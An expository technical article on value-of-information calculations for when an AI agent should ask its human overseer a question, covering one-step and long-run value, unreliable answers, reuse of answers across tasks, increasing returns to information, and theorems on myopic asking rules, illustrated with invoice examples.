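# One-step and long-run value of asking a human overseer

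## Asking a person or acting on a prediction: the one-step calculation

An AI agent acting for a person rarely has complete instructions. A request to book a flight may leave out the budget, and a request to clear a backlog of invoices may leave out what to do with the irregular ones. The agent can then ask the person, or predict the reply and act on that prediction. A real reply is usually more accurate than a prediction, but the person has to stop and give it. Decision theory has had a standard calculation for this choice since the 1960s. It compares how much the reply would improve the decision at hand with the burden of asking.

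The overseer is the person whose judgement the agent should follow and whom it can ask. A query is a question that the overseer actually answers, rather than one whose answer the agent predicts. The query cost is whatever the question takes from the overseer, measured in the same units as the value of decisions. Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin's *Active Collaborative Filtering*, a paper on recommender systems, lists delay, bandwidth and cognitive burden. The overseer model is the agent's probability distribution over what the overseer wants and how reliably the overseer answers. The agent uses this model both to make its free prediction and to estimate what a query would be worth.

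### What one answer is worth

The value of information is the expected gain in decision quality from learning something before deciding. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the calculation out for agents built on large language models, and their notation is convenient. Let θ stand for what the overseer wants, b(θ) for the probability the agent gives it, and U(θ, a) for the value of action a if θ is true. An agent that acts at once picks the action with the highest expected value, and so expects

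V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a), summed over θ.

Now suppose the agent first asks question q. Each possible answer y would move its belief from b to some new belief b_y, and the agent would then pick the best action under b_y. It does not know which answer will come, so it averages over them:

V_post(b, q) = Σ p(y | q, b) · V(b_y), summed over y.

The value of information is V_post(b, q) − V(b). Subtracting the query cost c gives the net value of the question:

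net value = V_post(b, q) − V(b) − c.

Under a one-step rule, the agent asks only if this number is above zero. The agent chooses its action after hearing the answer, so the average uses the action it would choose for each possible answer. All the benefit of asking comes from being able to choose different actions after different answers.

For example, an agent handles invoices that lack a supporting document. It assigns probability 0.7 to the overseer wanting such an invoice paid and 0.3 to the overseer wanting it held. A right decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking subtracts 0.5. If the agent does not ask, it pays the invoice, with an expected value of 0.7. If it asks and the overseer answers correctly, it makes the right decision either way, with an expected value of 1 before subtracting the 0.5. The answer is therefore worth 0.3 for this one invoice, and the net value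 of asking is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Under the one-step rule, the agent pays without asking and accepts a 30 percent chance of error.

More doubt would not change this. With two possible actions and these stakes, the value of a correct answer equals the smaller of the two probabilities, which is never more than 0.5. If the penalty for asking is 0.5, even an agent with no idea what the overseer wants would only break even by asking. Higher stakes would change the result. If a right decision were worth 10, the same answer would be worth 3, and the rule would clearly favor asking.

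An answer that leaves the action unchanged has no value. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that plans a candy blend using outdated prices for two ingredients. The true price of maltose changes the best blend, whereas the true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but leaves the best blend the same, so there is no point in asking for it. Tang and colleagues built 43 planning tasks pairing facts that change the best plan with similar-sounding facts that do not, and used an optimization solver to tell them apart. (Their solver measures the worst-case loss from not knowing a fact, while the formula above uses the expected loss, but both are zero when the same plan is best in either case.) Four recent language models uncovered the facts that mattered 39 to 52 percent of the time and the irrelevant ones 32 to 41 percent of the time,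 so current models, left to themselves, are evidently not doing anything close to this calculation.

The value of information also differs from information gain, which is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty, whether or not any decision changes. An agent may choose quite different questions depending on which of the two it maximizes. Boutilier and colleagues tested this on film ratings from 5,831 users. One method asked each user to rate the film whose rating would most improve the next recommendation. Another asked about the film whose ratings were most spread out, and hence most uncertain. The first method improved recommendations significantly more than random questions did, while the second was almost indistinguishable from random. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, found a similar but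 milder effect in a language-model assistant that answers ambiguous questions. With one of their models, methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty were nearly as accurate as the value-based method but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

### Answers that can be wrong

The invoice example assumed a perfect answer, but overseers misread questions, answer in haste and sometimes do not know the answer. The same formula still applies, because a less reliable answer changes the belief less.

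Suppose the overseer answers correctly nine times in ten, whichever answer is correct. The agent hears "pay" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and then assigns about 95 percent probability to "pay". It hears "hold" with probability 0.34, and then assigns about 79 percent to "hold". In both cases its best choice is to follow the answer, so it is right 90 percent of the time. The value of the answer has dropped from 0.3 to 0.2. At a reliability of 0.8 the value is 0.1, and at 0.7 it is zero. If an overseer who is right six times in ten says "hold", the agent still assigns 61 percent to "pay" and pays, so the answer has no value.

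In a choice between two actions, the decision maker is indifferent between them at some threshold probability, which is 0.5 here. If every possible answer leaves the probability on the same side of the threshold, the value of information is zero (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, 2013, first presented in 1991).

The agent therefore needs to estimate both what the overseer wants and how the overseer will answer. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) trained three separate models. One predicts the truth from the case alone, another predicts the human's response to the case, and a third predicts the truth from the case and the response together. Their system queries the human whenever the expected result with the response, minus a penalty for asking, is better than the expected result without it.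 They also found that a single reliability figure can be badly misleading. When pathologists checked slides of lymph-node tissue for cancer under time pressure, more than 68 percent of their errors fell in a region of the data that held only 10 percent of the cases. An agent that assumed average reliability everywhere would ask too often in that region and too rarely outside it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, the requests for approval that a coding agent shows before it runs a command. In a test with 1,053 paid professionals, Anthropic inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session, and the testers refused it only 13.6 percent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An agent might put a 1 percent chance on a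 command being dangerous. If a reviewer who refuses 13.6 percent of dangerous commands and no safe ones approves it, the agent should still put the chance at almost 0.9 percent, so it has learned almost nothing from the approval. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers were not working on their own code, so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary use. The kind of question also evidently matters a good deal, since the users who approved 97 percent of permission prompts rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent asked them to approve.

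Answers can also be incomplete. In the study by Tang and colleagues, when a plan was wrong, human participants left out the fact needed to correct it in 43 percent of their replies, compared with 7 percent for an uncalibrated simulated user. Agents that estimate the value of a question by simulating the person, as most of the recent ones do, may therefore overestimate how useful the answer will be.

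Asking the overseer is different from handing over the decision. An agent that asks can disregard a poor answer, so the value of information, before costs, is never negative. An agent that hands over the decision must accept whatever the overseer chooses. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study this second situation in *The Off-Switch Game*, where a robot proposes an action and a human either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off. The human's attention is assumed to have no cost. If the human always chooses correctly, the robot never loses by deferring, which they liken to the theorem that information cannot have negative value. If the human makes mistakes, deferring can be worse. Their example is a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone. In the invoice case, an agent that must obey an overseer who is right six times in ten expects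 0.6, but it could have expected 0.7 by paying without asking.

### Two meanings of "myopic"

Writers on this subject often call one-step rules myopic, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

The one-step rule is myopic in the sense that it counts only the present decision. The 0.3 in the invoice example is the gain on one invoice. What the agent learns about the overseer's view of missing documents may well also help with the next invoice, but the formula leaves out that benefit.

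Heckerman and colleagues use "myopic" in another sense, for a rule that assumes at most one question will be asked before the decision. They had in mind expert systems for medical diagnosis, which choose among many possible tests for one patient. A myopic system values each test as though the doctor would act immediately after seeing the result. If a test is worth its cost, the doctor runs it and the system repeats the calculation. Heckerman and colleagues point out that this procedure contradicts the one-question assumption, since it allows further tests.

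The assumption can stop an agent from asking when it should. Suppose the agent in the invoice example can ask the overseer two different questions, each of which returns the right verdict seven times in ten, with independent errors. One answer alone is worth zero, as shown above, so an agent that values questions one at a time will never ask the first. But if both answers are "hold", the probability that the overseer wants the invoice held rises to 0.7, and the agent should hold it. This makes the pair worth 0.084. An agent that asks the second question only when the first answer is "hold" will ask 1.42 questions on average, so the plan is worthwhile at any query cost below about 0.059.

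Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, show that the value of information does not always have diminishing returns, because it may take several observations to justify a change of action. Boutilier and colleagues give the same warning about pairs of film ratings. In one of the tasks that Tang and colleagues built, learning about a 25-minute limit on passengers' rides does not change the best plan for an agent that otherwise knows only the records, but it does for an agent that also knows the other hidden facts. When a measure of usefulness does have diminishing returns, a property known as submodularity, greedily choosing one observation at a time achieves at least about 63 percent of the best possible result. That guarantee does not apply to the value of information, though it is less clear how much this matters in practice. Heckerman and colleagues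 cite a 1968 study of a heart-disease system in which considering one observation at a time did not significantly reduce diagnostic accuracy.

The two kinds of myopia need different remedies. An agent that plans ten questions ahead about a single invoice may still give no credit for what the answers teach it about the next one, and an agent that counts the benefit to the next hundred invoices may still consider only one question at a time. In the basic invoice example, where the answer is perfect, only ignoring later invoices can do harm, because one answer settles the current invoice and a second question would add nothing.

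Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their own estimate "tractable but myopic". It assumes that the agent will act as soon as it has one answer, and they propose to address this with estimates that look several steps ahead. Unlike most such rules, theirs allows for a user correcting a wrong action without being asked. When corrections take little effort, acting first can be the better way to learn, and the agent in their tests did ask less.

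### The rule in a current system

The agent of Dong and colleagues is a clear example of the one-step rule in current research; Dong and colleagues presented it at the main computational linguistics conference in July 2026. It needs no training. At each turn, a language model does all the estimating:

1. The model states a probability for each thing the user might want, and drafts a small set of candidate questions with a limited range of answers, such as yes or no.
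2. For each question, the model predicts how the user would reply under each possibility, which gives a probability for every reply.
3. The agent adds each simulated reply to the conversation, has the model state its probabilities afresh, and works out the value of the best action under them.
4. It averages these values, then subtracts the value of acting now and the query cost.
5. If the best question has a positive net value, the agent puts it to the user, updates on the real reply and starts again. If no question has a positive net value, or the limit on questions has run out, it commits to an action.

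The third step is an approximation. Under Bayes' rule, the beliefs after each possible answer must average out to the belief before the question. A language model's restated probabilities may not do so, so the estimated value of a question can be too high or too low.

Dong and colleagues tested the agent in four domains, using two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a game of 20 Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess was worth 1. In a medical version with 15 possible diseases, a correct diagnosis was worth 10. A flight task gave the agent five of a user's past choices and asked it to predict the sixth. For a shopping task, the researchers removed details such as size and colour from the user's request. They compared the rule with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to ask, and asking until the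 model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

By their count, the one-step rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Its main advantage is that it responds to the stakes. In one animal game with a query cost of 0.05, it stopped after eight questions with the right answer, at a stated confidence of only 55 percent. Stopping only at 90 percent confidence would have taken seventeen questions. In a medical case, the 90 percent threshold stopped after nine questions on a wrong diagnosis, while the one-step rule continued to the thirteenth question and changed the diagnosis.

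The results vary with the query cost, however. For Gemini on the combined animal and medical games, Dong and colleagues report these scores, net of the cost of questions:

| Query cost | One-step rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (90% confidence threshold) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (90% confidence threshold) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (50% confidence threshold) |
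| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

In the last row, the one-step rule finished below an agent that never asks. With accurate beliefs, this could not happen on average, because the rule asks only when it expects to gain. The result suggests that the rule overestimated what the answers would be worth. Short-sightedness cannot explain the loss, since it makes a rule ask too little. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses, where the stakes were ten times higher.

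There is slight evidence of the opposite error, asking too few questions, when the query cost is low. With GPT-4.1 and a query cost of 0.01, the rule scored 14.14 on the combined games, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. But a fixed policy that used all 20 questions on the animals scored 14.40. The rule stopped after about 12 questions per animal and guessed right 76 percent of the time, against 87 percent for the fixed policy. Eight more questions would have added 0.08 in query costs and gained 0.11. Valuing questions one at a time could well make an agent stop early, although poor estimates could also explain the result.

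Both errors arise within a single task. The calculation carries no information from one task to the next, because the loop ends when the agent commits to an action and the next request starts from a fresh set of probabilities. This is right for the animal game, where one hidden animal gives no information about the next. In the flight task, however, each user has stable preferences about price, stops and airline, and an answer about any of them would be just as useful for the next booking. The test scores only one booking, and the rule counts the answer's value for that booking alone.

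## What the one-step calculation leaves out

To count what an answer adds to later decisions, the one-step calculation needs one more term.

Let n be the horizon, the number of decisions still to come after this one. Let F(b) be the total value the agent expects from those n decisions if it begins them with overseer model b and makes them as well as it can, minus the cost of any questions it asks along the way. As before, b_y is the overseer model after answer y, and p(y | q, b) is the probability of that answer to question q. The long-run value of the query, net of its cost, is

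[V_post(b, q) − V(b)] − c + [Σ p(y | q, b) · F(b_y) − F(b)], summed over y.

The first bracket is the value of information for the decision at hand, and c is the query cost. The second bracket is the expected future value under the updated overseer model minus the future value under the old one. A one-step rule sets the second bracket to zero.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) uses a decision framework with the same structure. It defines the value of asking as an immediate reward plus the best value obtainable after the answer, averaged over the possible answers and discounted because it comes later. The formula above omits discounting to keep the numbers simple. It also assumes that the agent learns nothing about the overseer when it acts without asking. If the overseer comments on mistakes, the agent should replace F(b) with the future value it expects after those comments, and the question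 will usually be worth less.

### Why the future term is never negative

An agent that updates correctly on a sound model never expects that learning more about its overseer will make it do worse later. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of the theorem behind this in 1967, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets it out step by step. The table below illustrates the result with the overseer who answers correctly nine times in ten. Each number is the probability that both the agent hears the answer at the top of the column and the action at the left of the row is right.

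| Action | Answer "pay" | Answer "hold" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the invoice | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Hold the invoice | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

An agent that decides without the answer must choose one row, and the best row gives 0.70. An agent that hears the answer first can choose the larger number in each column, which gives 0.63 + 0.27 = 0.90. It can never do worse than the first agent, because it could choose the same row in both columns. The two do equally well only if one action is best after every answer.

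Good wrote about one choice, but the argument also applies to a series of choices. The rows then become complete plans for the later decisions, including when to ask again and how to respond to each reply. An earlier version of the argument dealt with repeated choices. Torsell describes a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in which someone bets on each of many separate events. The total expected gain is at least as large with more evidence as with less.

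Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, also proves from the shape of the value function F that the future term cannot be negative. For any fixed plan, the expected value is a straight-line function of the agent's probabilities. F takes the best plan at each belief, so its graph follows whichever line is highest. This makes F convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. The beliefs after the possible answers average out to the present belief, and the average of a convex function over several points is never below its value at the average point. The future term is therefore at least zero. It is exactly zero if all the possible new beliefs lie on the same straight segment, where the same plan remains best.

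In 1951, David Blackwell proved the related theorem that one source of information is at least as valuable as another for every possible decision if and only if the second is equivalent to the first with noise added. An agent can therefore know that a careful answer is worth at least as much as a garbled version of it, leaving aside what it takes to get each one, even if it doesn't know what decisions it will face.

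These results rest on assumptions, most of which Skyrms spells out. One is that asking the question doesn't change what the agent is asking about. Skyrms illustrates a violation with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. An overseer whose views shift under questioning would violate the same assumption. Another assumption is that the agent's own choice isn't evidence about what the overseer wants, because the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which values actions partly for what they are evidence of.

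The agent must also trust its future beliefs, in the sense that it expects them to average out to its present ones. Skyrms shows that this condition is quite weak, because the agent need not know what form the answer will take. The restated probabilities of Dong and colleagues' agent may not meet even this condition. The guarantee is also relative to the agent's own probabilities, so an agent that overrates its overseer will expect to gain from an answer and may well lose.

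Finally, the agent must make good use of what it learns, which an agent following the one-step rule does not always do. Suppose it has 20 invoices to handle, thinks "pay" and "hold" equally likely, and can get a perfect answer at a cost of 0.45. The answer is worth 0.5 for the first invoice, so the agent asks, handles all 20 correctly and ends with 19.55. If it first gets a free hint that is right six times in ten, the perfect answer is worth only 0.4 for the next invoice, which is less than it costs. The agent then follows the hint, never asks, and expects a total of 12, which is 7.55 less than without the hint. An agent that planned for all 20 invoices would ask with or without the hint.

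### Using one answer many times

The simplest omitted benefit is that an answer can be reused. In the original invoice example, the probability of "pay" is 0.7, the overseer's answer is perfect and the query cost is 0.5. If N invoices with the same missing document remain, including the present one, and the overseer's view applies to all of them, one answer gains 0.3 on each invoice. The agent incurs the query cost only once, so asking gains 0.3N − 0.5 compared with never asking.

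The net value of asking is −0.2 with one invoice, as before, but 0.1 with two, so asking is then worthwhile. With 20 invoices, an agent that asks once expects 20 − 0.5 = 19.5, while an agent that always pays without asking expects 14. An agent following the one-step rule therefore forgoes 5.5. It never corrects this error, because it compares 0.3 with 0.5 at every invoice.

The 5.5 is the loss from never asking. An agent that pays the first invoice without asking, then asks about the second, expects 0.7 + 19 − 0.5 = 19.2, only 0.3 less than if it had asked at once. For an agent that plans well, F(b) already includes the option of asking later, so the future term is just the 0.5 saved by not having to ask later. For an agent that would otherwise never ask, the future term is 0.3 × 19 = 5.7.

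In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study the reuse of answers by web agents that shop, book travel and schedule meetings for one user. In their example, asking about seat preference carries a penalty of 0.15, and knowing the answer adds 0.05 to each flight booking. Waiting until the user books a flight does not help, because asking still loses 0.10 on that booking. Over four bookings, the answer adds 0.20, which is more than the penalty. They prove that if the gain from knowing a preference is below the penalty for asking at every task, a rule that counts only the current task never asks about it, however many tasks follow. If every relevant task gains the same amount, asking is worthwhile when the expected number of relevant tasks exceeds the penalty divided by the gain per task. For the invoices, this ratio is about 1.7, so two are enough.

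Wang and colleagues call the proposition an elementary consequence of the definitions. It is harder to establish how often preferences are worth acquiring only because they can be reused. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark with simulated users, 16 kinds of task and hidden preferences that the agent could ask about. They considered the missing preferences that were worth acquiring and that the agent had the resources to ask about. Over 20 tasks, 34.4 percent of these were worth acquiring only because they could be reused. A rule that counted only the current task acquired 5.1 percent of this reuse-dependent group, and a method that also counted later tasks acquired 80.3 percent. Among users who had such preferences, the method achieved 0.263 more net utility than the rule, on a scale where one task is worth at most 1.

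These shares depend on the tasks and costs that Wang and colleagues chose, so they show that the omission can matter, but not how much it matters for real users. Reuse also does not justify asking about everything. In the same benchmark, an agent that asked about every unknown preference did worse than one that asked nothing.

### Learning about similar cases

An answer can also improve decisions about cases the question did not mention. Suppose some invoices lack a purchase order and others lack a delivery note. The agent assigns probability 0.6 to the overseer wanting both kinds paid, 0.2 to wanting both held, and 0.1 to each of the two mixed possibilities. For either kind alone, the probability that the overseer wants it paid is again 0.7.

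The agent asks about purchase orders and gets a correct answer. If the answer is "hold", the probability that the overseer also wants invoices without a delivery note held rises from 0.3 to about 0.67, and the agent starts holding those too. On average, the agent gains 0.1 on each invoice without a delivery note, although it never asked about them. With one invoice of the kind it asked about and three without a delivery note, the question is worth 0.3 + (3 × 0.1) − 0.5 = 0.1. The one-step rule values it at −0.2 because it omits the gain on the three invoices without a delivery note.

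An answer about one kind of case produces a gain on the other only if the two are sufficiently alike. If the probability that the overseer wants both held were 0.15, with 0.15 for each mixed possibility, a "hold" answer about purchase orders would raise the agent's probability of "hold" for delivery notes from 0.3 to 0.5. Despite this large change, the agent would be exactly undecided about delivery notes, and the gain on those invoices would still be zero.

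Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, built a system that relies on such connections. It learns which preferences tend to go together from complete profiles of other users. People who want detailed explanations, for example, often also want worked examples. The system then asks a new user five questions and predicts the whole profile, including preferences it never asked about. Its responses matched the preferences of simulated users 80.8 percent of the time, compared with 68.5 percent for a model that learned to ask through reinforcement learning (a form of trial and error). Most of the improvement came from the learned connections. Adapting the questions to earlier answers saved only about one further question per interaction.

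Bose and colleagues tested predictions across preferences within one task, so their results do not show how well an answer carries over to later tasks. They note that the same user may want rigorous derivations in mathematics and intuitive explanations in biology.

Experimenters have long used the same effect. *Optimal Learning* (Powell and Ryzhov, 2018), a textbook on collecting information efficiently, describes a method for sorting through 87,000 possible drug combinations with only a few hundred experiments. The method works because many compounds share chemical parts, so testing one gives information about every other compound with the same parts. An agent that treated each compound, or each invoice, as unrelated to the rest would need far more tests.

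### Answers that are useful only together

Reusing an answer multiplies its value by the number of decisions it improves. Reuse does not help if one answer is worth nothing on its own, as with the two questions whose answers were each right seven times in ten.

Now suppose the overseer is right only 65 percent of the time, again with independent errors. One "hold" answer lowers the probability of "pay" from 0.7 to about 0.56. Paying is still the better guess, so one answer is worth zero, whether it applies only to this invoice or also to the next thousand. Two "hold" answers lower the probability to about 0.40, and the agent should then hold. Two answers are therefore worth 0.041 per invoice.

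| Number of answers | Value per invoice | Added by the last answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.112 | 0.021 |

The last column goes up and down because the agent changes its action only when "hold" answers outnumber "pay" answers by at least two. With an odd number of answers, the margin has to be at least three.

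At a query cost of 0.5, an agent could ask once and ask again only if the first answer is "hold". This plan costs 0.72 on average and is worth its cost when there are 18 or more invoices. But an agent that values questions one at a time will never ask the first one, because it calculates the value of that question across all 18 invoices as 18 × 0 = 0. The first answer alone would still be worth nothing if right decisions were worth ten times as much.

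Asking the same question twice helps only if the overseer's errors are independent. An overseer who has misunderstood the accounting policy will probably give the same wrong answer both times. The agent would then need to ask a different question about the policy or ask a second person.

The value of one answer also depends on what else the agent expects to learn. If the agent is sure to receive a second, equally reliable answer for free before it decides, the first is worth 0.041 rather than zero. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* makes the general point that the promise of free information can increase how much costly information people acquire.

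Remembering every answer does not by itself solve the problem. *Complementary Information and Learning Traps* (Liang and Mu, 2018) models a series of short-lived decision makers, each of whom chooses one source of information for a prediction and passes what it learns to the next. When sources are useful mainly in combination, the group can keep choosing inferior ones in the long run. An agent that has a memory but uses the one-step rule is in a similar position, because it keeps all its answers but chooses each question to improve a single decision.

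Even when every answer is useful, the best first question can depend on how many will follow. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) simulates an animal-guessing game with the language model GPT-5 and scores the questions against a set of 200 animals. Choosing the most informative next question left about 28.0 candidates after two questions and 20.3 after three. Looking two or three questions ahead left 25.8 and 18.0, respectively. The differences are modest, and they concern information gain rather than the value of decisions.

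### When the first small amount of information is worth nothing

The noisy overseer is one case of a more general result. In the invoice example, raising the overseer's reliability from 50 to 70 percent adds nothing to the value of a single answer, while raising it from 70 to 90 percent adds 0.2, so the returns to reliability increase rather than diminish.

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that something similar can happen even when the agent can adjust its action by small degrees. Suppose it can pay any fraction of an invoice. A slightly informative answer changes the best fraction only slightly, and small adjustments near the best choice hardly affect the expected result. The first small amount of information therefore has a marginal value of zero. If the penalty for paying the wrong fraction is the square of the error, doubling an answer's small edge over a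 coin flip roughly quadruples its value. Because the marginal value starts at zero and more information is eventually worth something, returns to information must increase over some range.

*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) examines the conditions for this result. The probabilities of the different answers must change smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero. With no information, a single action must be best whatever the answer, and the best action must change continuously as information increases.

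Both kinds of condition can fail with a human overseer. If the agent is exactly undecided between paying and holding, the slightest information helps, and an overseer who is right 51 percent of the time is worth 0.01 per invoice. An agent will rarely be exactly undecided, and the other failure seems more likely in practice. Suppose the overseer objects to 5 percent of the invoices that the agent should hold and to none of the others. This is very little information, but each objection shows for certain that the agent should hold the invoice. The overseer is then worth 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 per invoice, and this value grows in proportion to the rate of objections, starting from zero. Chade and Schlee give an example with the same structure.

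Increasing returns also appear when the amount of information is the number of measurements. *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) studies how to find the best of several alternatives through noisy tests. It shows that returns may increase at first but always diminish once each alternative has had enough tests. It is therefore often better to ignore some alternatives than to test all of them equally. For example, suppose the agent has ten unrelated kinds of invoice and can ask the 65 percent overseer ten questions. Asking one question about each kind is worth nothing, but asking two about each of five kinds is worth 5 × 0.041, or about 0.2, for every round of ten invoices.

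Powell and Ryzhov compare a weak observation to adding a new player to a team and seeing only whether the team wins. They write that increasing returns always arise when an observation has just two possible outcomes. The invoice example suggests this claim is too strong, because if the overseer is right nine times in ten, the first answer is worth 0.2 and the second adds only 0.036.

Economists still disagree about how general the result is. Chade and Schlee conclude that it requires severe restrictions on the kinds of information available. It does not hold in several well-known economic models, including some in which a buyer learns about a product's quality from repeated noisy observations. But Chade and Schlee also find that increasing returns are hard to rule out. With the same kind of observations and a different payoff, they construct a case in which every additional observation is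 worth more than the one before.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that whether returns to information increase depends on how one measures the amount of information. He measures it by how far the information moves the decision maker's beliefs on average, and information gain is one such measure. With this kind of measure, if each amount comes in its most useful form, returns never increase and the first small amount always has positive value. If each amount comes in its least useful form instead, the first small amount is worth nothing from almost any starting belief.

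The invoice example shows how much the form of the information can matter. One answer from the 65 percent overseer reduces the agent's uncertainty by about 0.056 bits on average. A perfect answer would remove all 0.88 bits, so a 6.3 percent chance of a perfect answer gives the same expected reduction. Yet the noisy answer is worth zero, while the chance of a perfect one is worth 0.019 per invoice.

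Whitmeyer's more favorable result therefore applies to an agent that can choose the form its information takes. An agent can sometimes do this, for example by saving its questions for an expert who is rarely available but almost always right. If it can only ask a hurried reviewer who is right 65 percent of the time, the first answer has value only if the agent plans to get at least two.

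## When a one-step rule provably asks too little

An agent with sound beliefs that follows a one-step rule may skip a question it should ask. Under a few conditions, though, it never asks when acting at once would be better. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves this for a single decision, and a short argument extends it to a series of decisions.

### Several questions before one decision

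Hay and colleagues had in mind programs that deliberate, such as a Go program that simulates games before it chooses a move. Before the program picks one of several actions, it can run any number of computations. Each computation subtracts c from its utility and returns some evidence about how good the actions are. After each result, the program either runs another computation or stops and takes the action with the highest expected value. The mathematics is the same wherever the evidence comes from, so a computation can also be a query to the overseer, and its result the overseer's answer.

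The optimal policy for this problem accounts for every sequence of computations that might follow. The myopic policy assumes that at most one more computation is possible, the same assumption Heckerman and colleagues described in medical expert systems. Theorem 7 of the paper states that whenever the myopic policy runs a computation, the optimal policy does too.

Thomas Ferguson's lecture chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives the idea behind the proof. If the myopic policy asks, then asking one question and acting on the answer has a higher expected value than acting now. The optimal policy does at least as well as that simple plan, so it cannot be to act now. In the earlier notation, with V*(b) for the value of the optimal policy,

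V*(b) ≥ V_post(b, q) − c > V(b).

The two policies need not ask the same question. The theorem says only that both ask something.

The overseer who is right seven times in ten has already shown that the converse is false, since two answers were worth having even though one was worth nothing. Ferguson's smallest counterexample involves no uncertainty. A player receives 1 for stopping now, 0 for stopping after one step and 2 for stopping after two. A player who looks only one step ahead stops now and receives 1 instead of 2.

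A one-step rule can also ask too little when the next question has some value, but not quite enough to justify asking it. In another of Ferguson's examples, a statistician estimates the rate of a rare event, and each observation adds one millionth of a unit to the loss. The next observation would reduce the expected squared error by about 0.99 millionths, so the one-step rule stops, and so does a rule that looks two observations ahead. Yet it is worth taking one observation and then, depending on the result, 40 more. If the event occurs, the estimated rate roughly doubles, and further observations become worth about twice as much.

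Stopping is sometimes right. Hay and colleagues prove that if the myopic policy would stop now, and would still stop after any possible results of further computation, the optimal policy also stops.

They also limit how much the optimal policy can ask. Its expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c, because no policy can gain more than perfect information would bring, and the optimal policy never spends more than it expects to gain. For a single invoice with a 0.7 probability of "pay", perfect information is worth 0.3. At a query cost of 0.05, the optimal policy asks at most six questions on average, however unreliable the overseer is.

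This limits the average run, but a particular run may be much longer. If successes and failures keep cancelling out, the optimal policy may keep sampling for any length of time, though very long runs are extremely unlikely. Some problems also have a firm limit on every run. For example, when the choice is between an option with a known success rate and one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the optimal policy takes at most 1/(4c) − 3 samples, which is 22 when the cost c is 0.01.

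Stopping too early visibly hurt performance in their simulations, where a program chose among 25 options with unknown success rates. Lowering the penalty for computation soon stopped helping the myopic policy, because the policy quickly reached a point where no single result could change its choice. A policy that considered, for each option separately, the value of sampling it many times did much better.

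### Copying the rest of the plan

Theorem 7 concerns one decision. Many Go programs keep their simulations and reuse them for later moves, and Hay and colleagues say that including this future value would require a nontrivial extension of the theory. The extension is easy for the narrower question of whether to ask the overseer at all.

If an agent has a series of decisions ahead and some question has a positive net value for the present decision alone, the agent's best plan includes asking a question now. Any plan that doesn't include asking now can be improved by adding this question. The agent uses the answer for the present decision, then follows the original plan exactly, including any later questions. The later decisions keep the same expected value, while the present decision gains V_post(b, q) − V(b) − c on average, which is positive.

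For example, suppose an agent has 20 invoices to handle, "pay" is correct with probability 0.7, and asking for a perfect answer subtracts 0.2 from the total. If the agent pays the first invoice without asking and asks about the second, the expected value is 0.7 + 19 − 0.2 = 19.5. The changed plan asks about the first invoice and then, because it copies the original plan, asks again about the second. Its expected value is 20 − 0.4 = 19.6, and the gain of 0.1 is exactly the one-step net value of asking. The copying is only a device for the proof. A sensible agent would use the first answer and skip the second question, which raises the total to 19.8.

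The example also shows why the argument needs an unlimited supply of questions. The copy asks two questions where the original asked one, so an agent with a fixed allowance might have to give up a more valuable question later. For the same reason, asking now must not make later questions more burdensome or their answers less reliable. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the refusal rate for dangerous commands fell as the session went on, which suggests that this is a real concern.

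A second condition is that the agent cannot postpone the decision. If it does not ask now, it must settle the present invoice without an answer, so its expected value from that invoice is at most V(b). If the agent could set the invoice aside until it knew more, that value might exceed V(b), and the comparison would fail.

Finally, the present action must affect neither the later situation nor what the agent learns. After hearing the answer, the agent may hold an invoice that the original plan would have paid. If payments draw on a shared budget, or if the overseer comments only on payments, holding the invoice changes the agent's future, and the agent may be unable to copy the plan. A later section covers cases where these conditions fail and waiting is better.

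When the conditions hold, the one-step rule never asks where a far-sighted agent with the same overseer model would act without asking. This assumes exact calculation. A planner that estimates the future by simulation can fail to ask even where the one-step rule would.

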